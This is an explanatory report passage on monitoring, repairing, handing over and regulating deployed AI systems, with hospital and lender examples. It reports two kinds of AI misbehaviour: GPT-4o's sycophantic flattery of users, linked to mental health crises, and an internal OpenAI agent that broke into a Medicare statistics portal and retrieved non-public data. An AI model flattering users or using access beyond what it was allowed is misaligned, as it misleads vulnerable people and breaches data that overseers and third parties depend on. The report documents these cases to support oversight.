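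OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints came quickly, and by Sunday the company had decided to reverse it. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults. By then, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

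OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT during 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a strong reason not to treat the rollback as a complete repair, although they can't show that ChatGPT caused each crisis or what would have happened with a different version.

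Later measurements are consistent with this. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its main replacement, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had trained the new model specifically to be less sycophantic, and it notes that editing a system prompt has less effect than further training. In October, another update reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they don't test whether the new release process would stop another sycophantic update.

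Outside evidence on the harm is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices, mostly economic ones, with or without a chatbot's advice. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the user's initial leaning. On average, 102 other models were about as sycophantic, and newer models were no worse than older ones. Yet the advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore distort everyday decisions less than many experts expected, but the experiment is weak evidence about long conversations with people in distress.

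The GPT-5 repair also had drawbacks. The main replacement did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for two kinds of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity.

### How a repair can break cases that worked

Retraining a model changes numbers that it uses for every case, including those it already handled correctly. A patient's risk score may drop from just above the alert threshold to just below it. Researchers call a change like this a negative flip when the old version was right and the new one is wrong. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when a classifier has to learn new categories.

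Suppose the hospital tests a retrained model on its saved set of 3,000 patients who deteriorated. The old version caught 2,400 and the new one catches 2,460, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 82%. But the new version finds 180 patients the old one missed and misses 120 the old one found. The negative flip rate, as Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define it, is

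$$P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right}) = \frac{120}{2400} = 5\%$$

Those 120 patients matter more if nurses have learned to trust the model on cases like theirs. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who relies on a model for her older patients. An update raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but adds errors for that group, and the doctor doesn't know. In experiments with people, Microsoft's researchers found that a more accurate update could make the human and the model perform worse together. They suggest adding a penalty during training for new errors on cases the old model got right:

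$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty for new errors}$$

A larger λ preserves more of the old model's correct answers but can limit improvement elsewhere. On data from three high-stakes fields, the researchers could increase the compatibility of updates up to a point with little loss of accuracy.

Rolling back can break cases too. If the hospital returned to the old version, it would regain the 120 patients but lose the 180. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that, in language models that judge search results, rolling back a successful upgrade could break many more cases than the upgrade had. A team should therefore test a rollback like any other change, if the emergency allows it.

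These losses are harder to see in language models because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. Suppose both versions get a question right 90% of the time. A single run of each will show a change from right to wrong 9% of the time. If the new version is right only 60% of the time, a single run of each will show the loss 36% of the time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points.

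Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. All nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons showed both gains and losses. They chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so these percentages would probably be smaller on easier work. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scores for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format could break.

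### Proving that the repair works

The team should rerun the fixed test cases from its baseline, as it would after any other change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures among these cases and using the results to decide whether to accept a change or roll it back. The team checks for broken rules, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, because the wording may differ harmlessly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests adding a few "canary" cases that reveal a shift in the model's characteristic behaviour.

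The team should also set separate limits for each kind of risk, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that deployers block any update that fails a limit for safety or performance. In the paper's exploratory tests, checks on specific risks found losses that overall scores missed. The hospital might accept new style errors in up to 2% of its discharge summaries but no new errors in a set of 300 drug doses.

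A repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of AI-written software repairs, describes quiet failures in which every step runs without an error but the result changes. For example, a label that should read "high priority" might appear as the number 3. Weak tests let such repairs through. Whoever writes the tests should therefore include cases the repairer never saw and compare the final result with what the user needed.

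To test the repair of the lender's fault, the team would first rerun known bad cases to confirm that the old version fails on them and the repaired one doesn't. It would then check random cases. If it found no failures in 600, it could rule out the old rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the discharge summaries. Ruling out a rate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 cases.

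Next, the lender can release the repair to 1% of its cases. If the repair introduces a new fault at the same 0.5% rate, it affects 10 cases a day instead of 1,000. Someone may notice the fault before the lender extends the repair to all cases, but a fault that takes months to show can go unnoticed at this stage.

If an update helps most cases but harms a few, the team might keep the old version for cases the update might harm. Sheng and Lu tested signals for identifying these risky cases, such as the new model's confidence and how much its answer probabilities had changed. No signal worked best for every task or update. Their method of sending risky cases back to the old model is only a proof of concept on small open models, so a hospital would do better to send them to a clinician.

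### Notice and redress

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how notice can fail when a developer is slow both to find a breach and to report it. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, at least 29 days later.

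OpenAI sent that notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the breach. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But for 83 days the agency didn't know about a weakness that someone else could have used.

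Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans penalties for AI companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". A legal deadline would help shorten the weeks OpenAI took to send the email, but not the nine days that followed. Providers and deployers should exchange the names of people who can receive urgent notices at any hour, and test those contacts during drills.

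Companies have some reason to wait, because early findings may be wrong and publicity about a weakness can help attackers. A private notice avoids most of these problems. The company can use it to explain what is known, what is still uncertain, and when the next update will come. Other organisations using the same system need the notice too, since they may have the same fault without knowing it.

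Redress starts with finding the people affected. After 30 days, the lender has processed six million applications. It can rerun them all on the repaired system to see which decisions change, but only if it kept the original inputs. If the fault affected 30,000 applications and changed the decision in a tenth of them, 3,000 people need a new decision. The lender should also have people check a sample of the results, because the repaired system makes mistakes too.

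Correcting the record may not be enough. A rejected applicant may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, and a patient may have missed a follow-up test that a discharge summary left out. The lender could offer to pay the extra interest, and the hospital could call the patient in for the test. An executive outside the team that runs the system should decide what to offer, since the team has reason to keep the count of affected people low.

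Redress is harder for a chatbot, because the provider often can't tell which users acted on a bad answer. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy rollback lists improvements to testing and communication, but describes no attempt to contact people who had followed the chatbot's advice. OpenAI could at least have shown a notice to everyone who used ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April, saying that its answers had been too agreeable and that users should reconsider any serious decision based on them.

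## Keeping the original developers involved

Suppose a new maintainer notices that a hospital's model ignores blood results more than 24 hours old. She assumes this is an oversight and changes the model to use them. Its sensitivity then drops, because old results make patients who have recently got worse look stable. The original developers had discovered this two years earlier but didn't write it down, and they now work on another product.

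### The argument for staying after launch

In *AI Product Management After Deployment*, Norman and Loukides (2020) argue that the original development team should remain heavily involved once an AI product is in use. A separate team can take over ordinary software, they say, because keeping a program running takes different skills from adding features to it. But many AI products depend on feedback loops, in which results from live use lead to changes in the model, and managing these loops takes the same skills as building the model. When the hospital model's sensitivity drops, for example, someone has to work out whether the patients or the data have changed, and may have to retrain the model. Norman and Loukides also expect real use to produce a long backlog of improvements to make.

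They want developers to support the people who respond to incidents "until they are proficient in resolving issues independently". Support would then end when those people can manage without it, whereas a fixed period of, say, three months could end before the first serious fault.

The article is based on experience and has no data, but interviews support part of its argument. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers who worked on products such as chatbots and autonomous vehicles. They describe the job as a continual loop of collecting and labelling data, experimenting, evaluating models and monitoring them for drops in performance. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), also based on interviews with 18 engineers, focuses on how the people responsible for models in repeated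 use keep performance up. Interviews like these can show that building and running a model overlap, but not that keeping the same people leads to fewer failures.

The contrast with ordinary software is also weaker than Norman and Loukides suggest, since DevOps already makes developers responsible for operating what they build. And even if running a model takes the same skills as building it, the hospital could hire other people with those skills. The case for keeping the original developers depends on whether they know things about this system that an equally skilled newcomer couldn't learn from the documents.

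### What documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called this understanding a "theory" and treated the code and documents as secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

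A programmer with the theory of a program can explain what each part is for, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to fit in a change. Naur thought written rules could never fully teach someone to make good changes. Good changes depend on noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already handles, which he compared to recognising a face or a tune.

In one of his two cases, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language and received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. In several major instances, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities the notes discussed at length and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions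 that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

The other case is closer to the hospital's situation. A company sold a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code. The company's fault-finders had worked on the system full time since the design stage and diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. The programmers who operated the system at each site had documents and full guidance from the company, yet regularly ran into difficulties the fault-finders could easily clear up.

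Naur says a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and people discover it is dead only when they need to change it. The hospital's model could run for a year in this state before drift forced someone to retrain it. To keep a program alive, Naur wants newcomers to work closely with people who already understand it, much as a music student learns an instrument from a teacher. He calls rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible" and would rather have a new team start again.

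That claim goes further than his evidence. Both cases come from his own experience or from people he knew, and they show only that good documents were not enough for some tasks. His argument also covers less of an AI system than of a compiler. The developers can explain why they chose certain data, a certain outcome and a certain alert threshold, but often nobody can fully explain why a trained model gave one patient a score of 0.3.

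### What happens when developers leave

If developers hold knowledge that documents lack, software should get worse when they leave. Mockus (2010) looked for this effect in a large project at the telecommunications company Avaya. Recent departures were associated with a higher chance of customer-reported defects, while arrivals had no apparent effect. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011), a review of the study, suggests that newcomers may have started with simple tasks. Aranda reports that organisational changes, including departures, explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults, though the code's complexity mattered more.

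Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015) and got a different result. After they adjusted for how many people shared ownership of the code, departures and arrivals were both associated with fewer defects. Layoffs were common at Avaya during the original study, whereas Chrome's team was growing fast. A departure probably does less harm when several colleagues know the same code. Some of Avaya's extra defects may also have come from the disruption of the layoffs rather than from lost knowledge.

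In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhou and colleagues used data from the same two companies to estimate how much knowledge a project could lose. They counted a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its owners had left. They also used a measure from finance to estimate how large an unusually bad loss could be. At Avaya, the loss the project would exceed only 5% of the time was about three times the average, so a team that planned for average turnover would be badly prepared for a round of layoffs. Their method for suggesting who should take over from a departing developer picked the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% of the time at Chrome. Successors reduced the risk of loss by at most 15%.

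Two studies of open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, examined what happens when all of a project's key developers leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) defines key developers as the smallest group who are the main authors of at least half of a project's files. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the study on many more projects.

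| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 popular ones | 36,464, many of them smaller |
| Lost all key developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Of those, later gained a new key developer | 41% | 27% |

Part of the difference between 16% and 90% comes from the choice of projects, and part may come from how the studies defined a developer as gone. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone if their last contribution came at least a year before the project's most recent one, so someone else had to have kept working on it. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had been inactive for a year, which could include developers who had finished a program that needed no further work. The studies' findings also differ on which projects survive. Survivors were younger and had fewer contributors in the 2019 study, but were older and had more contributors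 in the 2024 study.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken over abandoned projects, and 33 replied. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped, more than named any other factor. The most common obstacles were lack of time (seven people) and lack of access to the main code repository (five). In just over half of the surviving projects, everyone who took over had contributed before the key developers left. This fits Naur's account of how newcomers learn, but the survey included only people whose takeover had succeeded. The projects also often depend on volunteers, and Avelino and colleagues warn against applying the results to closed-source software. A hospital can pay someone new to take over a model, but that person won't have worked on it before the original developers left.

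### Handovers inside companies

For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard (2021) interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies. Seventeen worked in a multinational's maintenance department, so their position was similar to that of an AI system's maintainers. Most described documents that were missing, out of date or impossible to find, though a few said a good design document could replace an expert. One interviewee said the company had deleted a former employee's recorded explanations along with their other files. After an incomplete handover, one developer spent three or four long days locating a problem.

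Even good explanations had limited value until people had to use them. A manager at the multinational said handover sessions were fine as theory, "but practice is absolutely a different thing". A manager at another company had kept notes but never run the program, and had to puzzle out what the notes meant when it was time to run it.

Robillard also found that developers who move to another team in the same company can be no more help than those who have left. Some were too busy to answer, and others had forgotten what they built. At one company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to a few hours of work a month, and the developers forgot information they had never documented. Putting a developer's name on a contact list is therefore a poor way to retain knowledge. A developer who is meant to help in emergencies should work on the system regularly, perhaps by joining a drill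 every quarter.

*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to an AI handover. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about moving models from notebooks, which mix code with charts and comments, into live systems. Someone working in a notebook looks at each result before going on to the next step. Once the process is automated, nobody does this, so the team has to build checks instead. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". Their account suggests that developers should hand over their habits as well as their knowledge. If a developer always glanced at a chart of patients' ages before retraining, the maintainers need either the same habit or an automatic check.

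None of these studies compares similar AI systems that differ in whether their developers stayed or left. Together they give good reason to expect that a team loses useful knowledge when people leave abruptly, and that it keeps some of that knowledge if colleagues work alongside them before they leave. No one has measured how much harm this prevents in AI systems.

### A handover step by step

The hospital could organise its handover in five stages, each of which ends when the maintainers can do something new.

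| Stage | Developers | Maintainers | Ends when the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Write down decisions and failed attempts | Read them and ask questions | Can find the reason for every limit, input and exclusion |
| Shadowing | Do the work and explain it | Watch, then repeat it on a copy | Have retrained and tested a copy of the model |
| Leading with support | Stay on call and review changes | Handle alerts and propose changes | Seldom need help |
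| Rehearsal | Help to plan realistic faults | Find and contain the faults | Have dealt with the main kinds of fault |
| Release | Answer occasional questions | Run the system | Have passed a test that an outsider judges |

The records should begin during development, while people still remember their reasons. Shome and colleagues found that some practitioners moved their notes from notebooks into a permanent documentation system when a model went live. One explained that this let the team answer questions such as "why did we choose this model". Practitioners also removed abandoned experiments from the code because leftovers could confuse future maintainers. This is sensible as long as someone first records what the team tried, what happened and why they gave it up. The record can be short, since one line about old blood results would have been enough for the maintainer at the start of this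 section.

The reasons also help maintainers adapt a decision when conditions change. The hospital's action limit for monthly sensitivity is 72%, based on a tolerated loss of five points and 500 deteriorating patients a month. Suppose a ward closes and the number drops to 300. Maintainers who have only the figure of 72% can't tell whether it still makes sense. With the reasoning, they can recalculate it:

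$$0.75 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{300}} \approx 0.709$$

The new limit is about 71%. The original developers would also know which doctors had agreed to the tolerated loss, and could ask them whether it was still acceptable.

When the maintainers start to lead, they should propose changes themselves and have the developers review them. Naur's compiler case shows why this works better than asking the maintainers whether they have understood the documents. The second group did not know it had missed anything until the original developers saw its proposals.

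Maintainers may see too few live incidents to learn much from them. If the model has a serious incident every two months on average, and incidents are independent, there is a 22% chance that none will happen in a three-month handover. Rehearsals on a copy of the system give maintainers more practice. Someone could cut off a laboratory feed, switch a ward's thermometers to Fahrenheit, or lower the model's sensitivity for one group of patients so gradually that no alarm goes off at first. The maintainers shouldn't know which fault to expect, and at least one rehearsal should take place at night.

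Maintainers who solve ten out of ten faults in rehearsals could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of solving all ten. So the final test should also check their understanding. An examiner might ask them to explain why the team excluded certain patients, predict what a proposed change would do, and then run the change to see whether they were right. The maintainers should also have retrained the model and rolled it back without help.

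Someone outside both teams should judge the test. The developers may be eager to leave, the maintainers may prefer to keep them, and a manager may want to stop paying for two teams. The hospital should repeat a shorter version of the test every year, because maintainers leave too.

### How Google shares the work

Google has long experience of transferring software from its developers to site reliability engineers (SREs), who specialise in keeping services running. There is fewer than one SRE for every ten developers, so SREs take over only some services. Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* describes the process. One to three SREs review the service against a checklist that covers, for example, whether it reports all its errors and whether an update can affect too much of it at once. They fix the weaknesses with the developers, then train the rest of the SRE team through lessons and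 practical exercises. The SRE team takes over responsibility gradually, and the developers stay available as advisers and backup.

Taking over a service this way typically took two or three SREs two or three quarters, which is one to just over two years of one engineer's work if they worked on it full time. Google now prefers to involve SREs from the design stage, when changes are easier to make and the SREs can learn why the developers accepted certain compromises.

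The developers stay partly involved after the transfer. Google's *SRE Engagement Model* recommends that they keep a small share of the operational work, perhaps with one developer permanently in the on-call rotation. This keeps recurring problems visible to the people who can fix their causes. If a service becomes unstable, the SREs normally return it to its developers for a short time and take it back once it is stable. During that time the developers get the alerts at night, which gives them a strong incentive to repair the service properly.

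Google describes two cases in which SREs withdrew for good. In one, the SREs supported tools that protect Google's products from abuse. The developers needed to react to attacks quickly, but the SREs wanted to analyse each change first. Over several years, some of the developers formed their own infrastructure team and learned operations from the SREs through an exchange programme. The SREs then stopped supporting the tools directly. According to Google, reliability didn't suffer and development sped up.

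The other case involved a data analysis system that earned the company a lot of money. After about a decade of cooperation, the SREs were running the old system while the developers concentrated on its replacement, and communication broke down. Google disbanded the SRE teams and gave the old system back to the developers. The developers knew its internals better and could resolve problems faster, but they also had more operational work and had to learn the system's details quickly from the departing SREs. Maintainers evidently learn things the developers don't know, so knowledge can be lost when a system is handed back as well as when it is first handed over.

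In these accounts, a company describes its own practice and gives no figures on failures before and after adopting it. For AI, the readiness checklist should also include sensitivity, the share of alerts that are correct, and results for subgroups, because a hospital's model can respond in a tenth of a second, never go offline, and still miss a third of deteriorating patients. A hospital that bought its model can return it to the developers only if the contract allows it.

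### Objections to keeping developers

Even honest developers may overlook faults when they assess their own work. They tend to test the cases they had in mind when they built the system, and they may define success in a way that favors it, as Epic arguably did with its definition of sepsis. They may also dismiss an early warning as noise, and new maintainers may not feel able to disagree.

Keeping the original developers involved can also deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. If the maintainers call the same developer about every problem, they may never learn to solve one themselves. Suppose each person has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. If only one person understands the model, there is a 39% chance that nobody will after three years. With two people the chance is 15%, and with three it is 6%. These figures assume that people leave independently, but layoffs can remove a whole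 team at once. The hospital can check whether knowledge is spreading by tracking the share of incidents that maintainers resolve without the developers. If that share hasn't risen after six months, the developers should stop fixing things and spend their time teaching.

The time a developer spends helping is easier to estimate than the benefit. One day a week for six months and one day a month after that comes to about 32 days in the first year. While the hospital's laboratory feed was broken, leaving the model on meant about nine more missed patients for every week that the cause went undiagnosed. If a developer's help shortened such an incident by even one week, the hospital would probably consider the time worthwhile. For a tool that sorts incoming letters, it would be hard to justify more than good records and an occasional question to the developer.

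Keeping the original developers or arranging a handover also doesn't help with faults that nobody on the team ever understood, such as the compiler bug that Anthropic's engineers exposed in 2025 when they removed a workaround.

### Combining developers with independent review

Concern about developers judging their own work is a good reason to limit their role, but not to remove them. Bank rules on independent validation separate building a model from approving it, and a hospital can do the same. The original developers can explain the system, help find the causes of problems and write repairs. People who had no part in building it should choose the test cases, measure performance, set the limits with clinicians and decide whether a repaired system may restart.

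Reviewers should examine the data and write down their findings before they question the developers, then record any conclusion they change as a result. If they hear the developers' explanation of a drop in sensitivity first, they may check only that explanation. The developers' answers are still valuable because some apparent faults have innocent causes, such as a change in how the hospital counts alerts.

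Reviewers should also keep some test data to themselves. The hospital's saved set includes 3,000 patients who deteriorated. The hospital could let the developers use half of them and reserve the other half for reviewers. Sensitivity measured on 1,500 patients has a margin of error of two percentage points, which is precise enough to approve most repairs. If the developers saw all 3,000, they could unintentionally tune a repair to those patients, and it would then score better on them than on new patients.

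Google's readiness review is only partly independent. SREs can refuse to take over a weak service, so they can insist on improvements. But Google also wants them to work almost as members of the development team, which helps them learn the system and makes it harder for them to criticise it. A hospital could have its maintainers work this closely with the developers and have a separate group, such as a statistician and two doctors from another department, review the results once or twice a year.

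Correcting the health-cost algorithm involved both roles. Outside researchers found the bias, and the manufacturer then worked with them on a better prediction target.

### Support for systems an organisation buys

A hospital that buys a model can't decide which of the provider's employees stay on the project, so it can only negotiate for access to people who understand the system. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost all health systems now have committees and validation studies for new AI tools, and asks who checks the same tool eighteen months later. It adds that AI features switched on inside business software the hospital already uses may never go before a committee. Such features may also come without any handover.

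In *AI is a living organism* (Dyrda, 2026), two chief medical information officers, from Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians, discuss what vendors owe health systems after launch. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on a brief in which the American Medical Association gives developers, physicians and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and wants each to be accountable for its part. The association represents doctors, who have an interest in sharing liability with vendors, but the division also makes practical sense because a doctor can't retrain a vendor's model.

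A promise of "ongoing support" may get the hospital only a help desk that can reset passwords. It would do better to specify what the support has to achieve:

- an engineer who can diagnose the model responds to a serious fault within a set number of hours, including at night
- the provider gives notice before it changes the model or switches on a new AI feature
- the hospital receives the reasons for the model's inputs, exclusions and limits, and a summary of what the developers tried and rejected
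- the provider joins a rehearsed incident every year
- the hospital may test the model independently and share the results

The yearly rehearsal shows whether the provider still has anyone who can diagnose a fault. This makes it a better safeguard than naming particular developers in the contract, since they may resign or forget the system after moving to another team. Support should also last at least until the maintainers have been through one retraining of the system.

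Relying on the provider makes it harder for the hospital to switch to a competitor, and the provider can raise its price when the contract is renewed. To limit this, the hospital should own its logs, saved cases and test results in a format that other software can read. The contract should require the provider to help the hospital move to another system, and to keep the old version running until the move is complete. Some customers also have a third party hold a copy of the code in case the provider goes out of business. By Naur's argument, that copy would be of limited use without someone who understood it, so the hospital should also try to secure the right to hire the provider's engineers in that case. Small hospitals may be unable to win these terms alone, but they could negotiate as a group.

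### Code written mostly by AI

All these arrangements depend on a person having understood the system, which is less certain when AI writes most of the code. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

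The percentage doesn't measure how much the engineers understand. Naur didn't consider typing the code the important part of programming. An engineer who decides how a system should work, questions the AI's choices and rejects poor ones may understand it well without having written a line. Another engineer, listed in the records as responsible in the same way, might accept any code that passes its tests, and then the program could be dead in Naur's sense on the day it launches.

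An AI model can do part of the original developers' job by explaining unfamiliar code, suggesting changes and finding faults. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, found the memory bug in Claude Code that human reviewers had missed. This weakens Naur's claim that nobody can recover a program's theory from its text. But a model that reads the code afterwards may give a plausible but wrong reason for a decision. If the team ignores old blood results because a doctor once noticed a problem with them, the model can't learn that reason from the code alone.

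AI-assisted development could leave better records than people usually do, because the sessions can include the engineer's instructions, the failed attempts and the reasons for dropping them. The team should save these sessions and write a short summary of each important decision, since nobody will read thousands of pages during an incident. The team also needs to plan for the supplier retiring the model that wrote the code. Before that happens, the maintainers can give the replacement model a few past faults to diagnose and see whether it finds the known causes.

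The release test works for this code too. Maintainers should be free to use AI in most rehearsals, as they would in a real incident, but they should do at least one without it, in case the AI service fails at the same time as the hospital's model. A named person should be able to predict what a change will do before asking the AI to make it.

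## What regulators require and how far it is done

Most rules on monitoring AI systems specify who must monitor and who must be told about a serious failure. They seldom specify what to measure or how bad a result has to be before someone acts, so organisations have to set their own baselines and action limits. The table compares the main rules in the European Union and the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

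| Rule | Who | What | How often | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Performance throughout the system's life, under a written plan | No set interval | National authority, within 15 days of a serious incident (10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure) |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Operation, following the provider's instructions | No set interval | Provider and national authority, immediately after a serious incident |
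| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency with a high-impact use | Performance and harm to the public | Continuing, with periodic human review | Office of Management and Budget, through a yearly inventory |
| US device reporting rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries (manufacturers also report malfunctions) | When they occur | FDA, usually within 30 days for manufacturers and 10 working days for a hospital reporting a death |
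| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | No set interval | State emergency office within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| US bank guidance SR 11-7 (2011) | Bank | Each model in use | Review at least once a year | Its board and senior managers |

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act covers two kinds of high-risk system. One kind serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as scoring borrowers or deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The other is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical AI tools do. The hypothetical lender's system would be the first kind if it scores borrowers, and the hospital's model for predicting deterioration would probably be the second.

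The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for AI systems used for listed purposes to 2 December 2027, and for those in products to 2 August 2028. The preamble cites delays in technical standards and in establishing national authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, including Article 26, so the deployer's duty to monitor has not yet begun.

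It is harder to establish when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. They are in Chapter IX, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay applies only to Chapter III. Under the interpretation in Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, providers of AI in products have had to monitor their systems and report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, earlier than originally planned.

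A provider could reasonably argue against this that it has no high-risk system to monitor until the later dates, because Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III and doesn't apply until then. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan. A careful provider would probably still follow both articles now, rather than risk finding out after a serious incident that the argument fails.

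The uncertainty matters less for medical devices, since EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. Article 73 leaves most device incidents to that law and adds a reporting duty only for breaches of fundamental rights.

Systems already on the market may stay outside the high-risk rules for years. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model with no additional obligations unless the design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason not to fix a drifting model. If the hospital's model lost five points of sensitivity, retraining it might trigger the full set of obligations, and it is unclear from the preamble whether retraining counts as a significant change.

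### What the EU duties involve

Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, a provider has to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, including data from deployers, and check that the system still complies with the Act. The Act originally required the Commission to write a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with a voluntary template so that providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation. Authorities may therefore receive plans that are hard to compare.

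Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, though a lender that waits 12 months to learn whether borrowers default needs to keep them longer.

Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident. The deadlines start when the provider learns of the incident, and the first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause, which is another reason to save the faulty version before a rollback. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025 to help providers prepare.

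The Omnibus also changed the rules on using sensitive personal data to find bias. The original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems, if no other data would suffice. Two of its conditions make monitoring harder. The organisation must not pass the data to anyone else, so a hospital relying on the exception couldn't send patients' ethnicity to the provider that has to make the repair. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so if the bias returned, the hospital would have to collect the data again to detect it.

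### US rules for agencies, banks and frontier developers

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies one year to meet a set of minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before launch, monitoring afterwards, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing.

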